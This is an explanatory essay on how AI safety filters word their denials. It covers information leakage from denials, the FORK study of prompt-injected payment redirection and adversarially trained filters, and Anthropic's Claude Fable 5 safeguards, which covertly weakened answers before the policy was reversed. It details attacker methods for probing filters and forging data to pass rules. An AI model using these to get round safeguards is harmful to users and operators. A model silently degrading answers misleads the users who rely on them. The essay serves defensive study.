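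H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

An attacker learns little from an answer they could have predicted. If they put the chance of a denial at 1%, finding out whether the request was blocked gives them about 0.08 bits on average. At 50%, it gives them one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry, and twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰). A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so each answer could carry up to log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. The attacker could also use scores to see whether a change brought a blocked request closer to the threshold, which they can't tell from identical denials. Hiding the score therefore slows an attacker down considerably, but the denials still leak information.

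Man and colleagues cite an example from cryptography. In 2002, Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker could decrypt a message if a server revealed only whether the message's padding, the filler at its end, was valid. Recovering a byte took about 128 queries on average.

A filter can leak a confidential list in a similar way. Suppose the shop's assistant may send customers' addresses only to twelve approved couriers, and the shop doesn't want outsiders to know which ones. Someone who could make the assistant try sixty couriers would learn the whole list by seeing which attempts went through, even if every denial used the same words. Rewording the denial can't prevent this, so the shop would have to limit the number of attempts.

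Researchers have shown that someone who collects enough of a classifier's answers can train a copy that behaves much like it, then test attacks on the copy without querying the original again.

OWASP advises operators to remove confidence scores from responses, or to round them if users need them, as they might in medical decision support. It warns that attackers can still estimate the score by making small changes to an input and seeing when the result changes. Operators should therefore look for series of queries as well as suspicious individual ones. A group of very similar inputs from one account may mean that someone is searching for a version that passes. Operators should compare inputs over a period of time, because an attacker can send unrelated requests between the similar ones.

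OWASP also recommends rate limits. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours at one query a minute. With 100 accounts, the same attack would take 100 minutes, so per-account limits also need some control over who can open accounts.

Legitimate users can also send a suspicious series of inputs, and OWASP gives the example of people who test a system methodically. A generic denial can make honest users look more like attackers, because someone who rewords a wrongly blocked question five times sends five very similar inputs. An operator who suspends accounts for repeated denials should check how many of those accounts belong to people who were just trying to get an answer.

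### Three messages about a rent payment

When a filter blocks an agent's tool call, the agent usually receives the denial message and decides what to do next. Man and colleagues, most of them at AWS, studied what that message should contain. In their main example, a user asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and update the rent payment to match. The notice raises the rent from €1,100 to €1,200, but an attacker has added a false instruction to pay a different account. The agent proposes a payment with the right amount and the wrong recipient, and the filter blocks it.

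| What the message contains | What the agent does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the request can't be completed as it stands | Gives up on the rent increase | Knowledge that the filter blocked the call |
| The rule: a recipient must appear in at least two transaction records | Looks for a second record | A condition to meet, by forging that record |
| The user's request: it covers the amount, not the recipient | Proposes €1,200 to the old recipient | No condition that a false claim could meet |

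The second message reveals a test that the attacker can pass by planting more false data. The third depends on the user's original request, which the attacker can't change, and still gives the agent enough information to fix the payment.

The researchers ran the first and third approaches five times each. With the fixed message, the agent never made the rent increase. With FORK, the filter they developed, it did so in four of the five runs. In one of those four, false payment details had led the agent to try to change the user's Spotify subscription. The filter's message identified which transaction was the rent, and the agent corrected its mistake.

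### Training against an attacker who reads every message

FORK assumes an attacker who can read the agent's actions, the tools' results and every denial, but not the filter's private reasoning. The attacker can also alter tool results and the version of the user's message that the agent receives. The filter gets a protected copy of the user's request and the operator's description of what the agent may do. Only this copy and the description can authorise a new action with consequences. For example, a tool result can supply an account number but cannot authorise a payment to it.

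Man and colleagues also test a harder case, in which the user is the attacker, so the filter has no trustworthy request to compare with the agent's actions.

In FORK, a message is safe if it helps the legitimate task recover without increasing the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding. FORK learns to write such messages by revising a library of written rules, without changing the underlying language model. Some rules govern whether to block, and others govern how to word the denial. The filter makes its decision before writing the message, so that the goal of writing a helpful message doesn't influence what it blocks.

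The attacker is another language model with its own library. Each of the 65 training cases pairs a legitimate goal with a harmful one in the same simulated setting. The attacker makes five attempts in a row and can use the denials from earlier attempts to plan later ones. Software checks what changed, such as the recipient of a payment, because either model might wrongly report success. Language models then revise both libraries. If an attack succeeds after a denial, the decision may have been too lenient or the message too revealing. If the legitimate task is completed after a denial, the message probably helped.

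A filter trained only against the newest attacker could become vulnerable to an older one again. The researchers therefore keep every version of both sides and measure M, a table of how often each attacker succeeds against each filter. They choose the mixture of attackers x by solving

max over x of [ min over y of xᵀMy ]

where y is a mixture of filters. They choose the filters with the same formula reversed. With two versions of each and invented success rates, the table might be:

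| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 40% | 20% |
| Attacker 2 | 10% | 30% |

Attacker 2 is better against the newer filter but much worse against the older one. If the researchers use each attacker half the time, the average success rate is 25% against either filter, so neither filter can do well by specialising. The researchers would therefore train the next filter against both attackers equally.

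On the training cases, average attack success fell from 51.0% to 32.7% after two updates to the filter, and two more brought no further gain. The researchers used the version from the second update for all their tests. One of its rules keeps an action blocked if the agent proposes it again in different words or in smaller pieces. Another requires the filter to separate an unauthorised part of an action from the rest, as in the rent example.

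### FORK on four benchmarks

The table gives attack success rates averaged over three agents, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as FORK's guard model. The comparison column shows the best of three existing defences on each test.

| Test | Does the attacker adapt to denials? | No filter | Best existing defence | FORK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | No | 11.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| MT-AgentRisk | No | 70.6% | 31.2% | 9.1% |
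| STAC | In the last two turns | 90.7% | 71.8% | 11.5% |
| FORK-World, honest user | Yes | 78.4% | 55.0% | 14.1% |
| FORK-World, attacker is the user | Yes | 62.5% | 47.9% | 27.5% |

MT-AgentRisk spreads harmful tasks over several turns, and STAC builds them from tool calls that each look harmless on their own. FORK-World is the researchers' own benchmark, with 677 scenarios adapted from published ones. Without a filter, the two strongest agents fell for at most 0.2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 66% to 74% of the attacks in FORK-World scenarios where the user was honest. Adaptation explains only part of the difference, because the FORK-World attacker could also alter the user's message and had five attempts at each scenario.

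On FORK-World, agents using FORK completed 87.1% of legitimate tasks when there was no attacker, compared with 87.6% without a filter. The scoring inflates these rates for every system tested, because a task counts as completed if any of five attempts succeeds, and a real user may give the agent only one. In another of the paper's examples, the agent using FORK completed a request for flight and car-hire information in three of five attempts, which would count as a complete success.

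### How much did the explanations help?

The fall from 78.4% to 14.1% measures the whole filter, including its access to a protected copy of the user's request. To find out what the messages contribute, Man and colleagues compared several versions on one agent, with the smaller Qwen3-32B as the guard model:

| Version | Attack success | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 95.0% | 73.8% |
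| Fixed message, no learned rules | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanations following hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Full FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% |
| FORK, trained with an attacker who couldn't read the messages | 39.5% | 61.9% |

Full FORK, the trained filter that explains its denials, completed 9.8 percentage points more legitimate tasks than the version with a fixed message, and attacks succeeded at almost the same rate against both. Nearly all the protection therefore came from the basic design. The training allowed the filter to give explanations without making it much less secure.

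The hand-written rules instructed the filter not to reveal how it detected attacks or suggest steps that an attacker could satisfy with a false claim. Even so, explanations written under these rules let attacks succeed in about 43 more of the 474 scenarios than the fixed message did, and raised completed tasks by only 1.5 points. An operator who only tells a guard model to explain its denials carefully could therefore take on most of the risk for little benefit.

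Another test better isolates the effect of the wording. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guard model, the researchers kept FORK's learned decision rules and changed only the messages. Under attack, the agent completed 60.1% of legitimate tasks with the fixed message and 86.1% with the learned messages. About 22% of attacks succeeded either way. With the learned messages, the agent also needed 19.0 tool calls per completed task instead of 25.8, presumably because it wasted fewer on guessing what to change.

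These results are the best evidence that a filter can explain its blocks without helping attackers, but the researchers trained each version only once. The choice of guard model also matters. When Qwen3-32B protected an agent running on GPT-5.6, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 93.3% without a filter to 79.7%. Man and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who prepared against the finished filter might find weaknesses that their own attacker missed.

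### Different messages for different readers

The shop's employee can read the filter's messages, but the person who hid the white paragraph in an email usually can't. The shop could therefore show the employee the blocked action and the passage that triggered the block, and send the customer an ordinary note saying that someone will reply later. This avoids much of the trade-off, as long as the details stay inside the shop.

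If the filter sends the details of a blocked attack to an assistant that also writes to customers, the assistant could include them in a reply to the attacker. It's safer to put the details in a log or a separate window for staff, and give the assistant only what it needs to continue. A public chatbot has no separate staff user to inform, because the person who typed the attack also reads the denial.

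### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

A provider can also hide the fact that a safeguard has acted, which tells users even less than a generic denial. Anthropic tried this when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), the hidden safeguards reduced the model's capabilities for people developing frontier language models, in work such as training pipelines or chip designs.

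Users objected to the policy, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI and chip industries, was among those who called it "secret sabotage". By Thursday, Anthropic had apologised for what it called "the wrong tradeoff" and changed the policy so that flagged requests would fall back visibly to another model. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) also reported the reversal.

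Anthropic also said it had hidden the safeguards because people can probe a visible safeguard more easily, so the provider has to make it broader and it blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic is right that visible safeguards are easier to probe, and FORK's ablation supports the idea that attackers benefit from feedback. But a hidden safeguard has false positives too, and each one can do more harm, because the user may rely on a deliberately weakened answer instead of using another tool as they could after a denial. A researcher comparing models would record the result as Fable 5's real ability, and a developer might spend days looking for a bug in their own code.

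Hidden safeguards also make false positives harder for the provider to find than visible ones, which generate complaints, because affected users don't know they have anything to report. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. The model still blocked work with both beneficial and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology.

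### Anthropic's current categories and charges

Anthropic now tells developers which broad policy area led to a block. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories, and the response normally includes a short explanation as well. (Anthropic calls these blocks refusals, although classifiers produce them.)

| Category | What the request might involve | Charge if blocked before any output? |
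|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Malware or other cyberattacks | No |
| "bio" | Dangerous biological methods | Yes |
| "frontier_llm" | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| "reasoning_extraction" | Getting the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
| "general_harms" | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

The "frontier_llm" category covers the kind of work that the hidden safeguards affected in June, and Anthropic says harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. When a block fits no named category, both the category and the explanation are empty. A category helps a legitimate user more than a generic denial, without revealing the score or the exact rule. The application's developer receives this information and decides how much to pass on to the user.

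A specific explanation can help developers find a cause they might not suspect. A developer may have asked the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before each answer, perhaps in a tool description written months ago. If the denial is generic, they might blame the user's question. If they see the "reasoning_extraction" category, they know to check their own instructions. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation of the answer instead of the reasoning.

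Anthropic charges for some blocks to discourage people from testing its safeguards on a large scale. It charges only in the categories where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. The August change to the biology safeguards probably helped the "bio" category qualify. If the classifier stops a response partway, though, the customer pays in every category for the input and whatever the model had already written.

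Charging for blocked requests makes repeated probing more expensive, but a determined attacker may be able to afford it. At a hypothetical one cent per request, 10,000 attempts would cost $100. The rate limits may matter more, because blocked requests count towards them even when they are free. Customers also pay for wrongly blocked requests in the charged categories, which is a good reason for Anthropic to keep checking the false-positive rates there.

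### Falling back to another model

A fallback sends the blocked request to another model instead of returning a denial. Developers can let Anthropic choose the model for each category or name up to three themselves. The second model may be less capable, so its answer may carry less risk. It can still refuse, and some categories have no recommended fallback.

The response names the model that answered and marks where the change happened. If the first model had already started streaming a response, the second continues from that text. Later messages in the conversation can go directly to the second model for about an hour, which avoids the same block on every turn. Users may therefore get a weaker model for more than the question that triggered the filter, but the application can tell them when this happens.

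Switching models can add a charge because the second model has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic offers a credit for most models to cover the cost of storing that processed conversation twice. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes the credit for Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock. The developer has to use it within five minutes and send exactly the same conversation, so someone who edits the blocked prompt can't claim it.

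Fallbacks can fail without causing an ordinary error. If the fallback model is too busy, the developer gets the original refusal. If an agent starts other agents, they don't inherit the fallback setting. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and responses from fallback models, then tracking the difference. If an application records 200 blocked requests in a day and fallback models answer 170, then 30 got no answer. An increase in that number could mean a fallback setting is missing.

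This arrangement suits questions that are dangerous only if a very capable model answers them. It would work poorly for the white paragraph in the shop's email, because a second model would read the same attack string, and a weaker one might be more likely to follow it. The shop should remove the email from the task or send it to a person, and let the assistant continue with the other complaints.

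### A refusal as a clue about the code

A block can also reveal something about the material the user submitted. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described a technique called Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* explains that guardrails meant to stop models from helping attackers can also point defenders to problems they can act on. If a safeguard stops a model's review of a program at one particular file, that file may contain an exploitable weakness.

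Suppose a company reviews 1,000 files, 20 of which have a serious flaw. A safeguard blocks the review of half the flawed files and 5% of the others, so it blocks 10 flawed files and 49 others. These rates are invented, but they show how knowing which files were blocked could help. About 17% of the blocked files have a serious flaw, compared with 2% of all the files. A security team with limited time would benefit from examining the 59 blocked files first, though it would miss half the flawed files if it stopped there.

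A blocked file is a less useful clue if someone has planted text in it to trigger the filter. Naming the category of the refusal can make the clue more specific. A "cyber" refusal points towards a security problem, while a "bio" refusal in ordinary business software would suggest planted text or a mistake. Attackers can get the same clue if they have a copy of the code, which is easy to get for open-source software. A fixed message wouldn't prevent this, because the useful information is which file the filter blocked.
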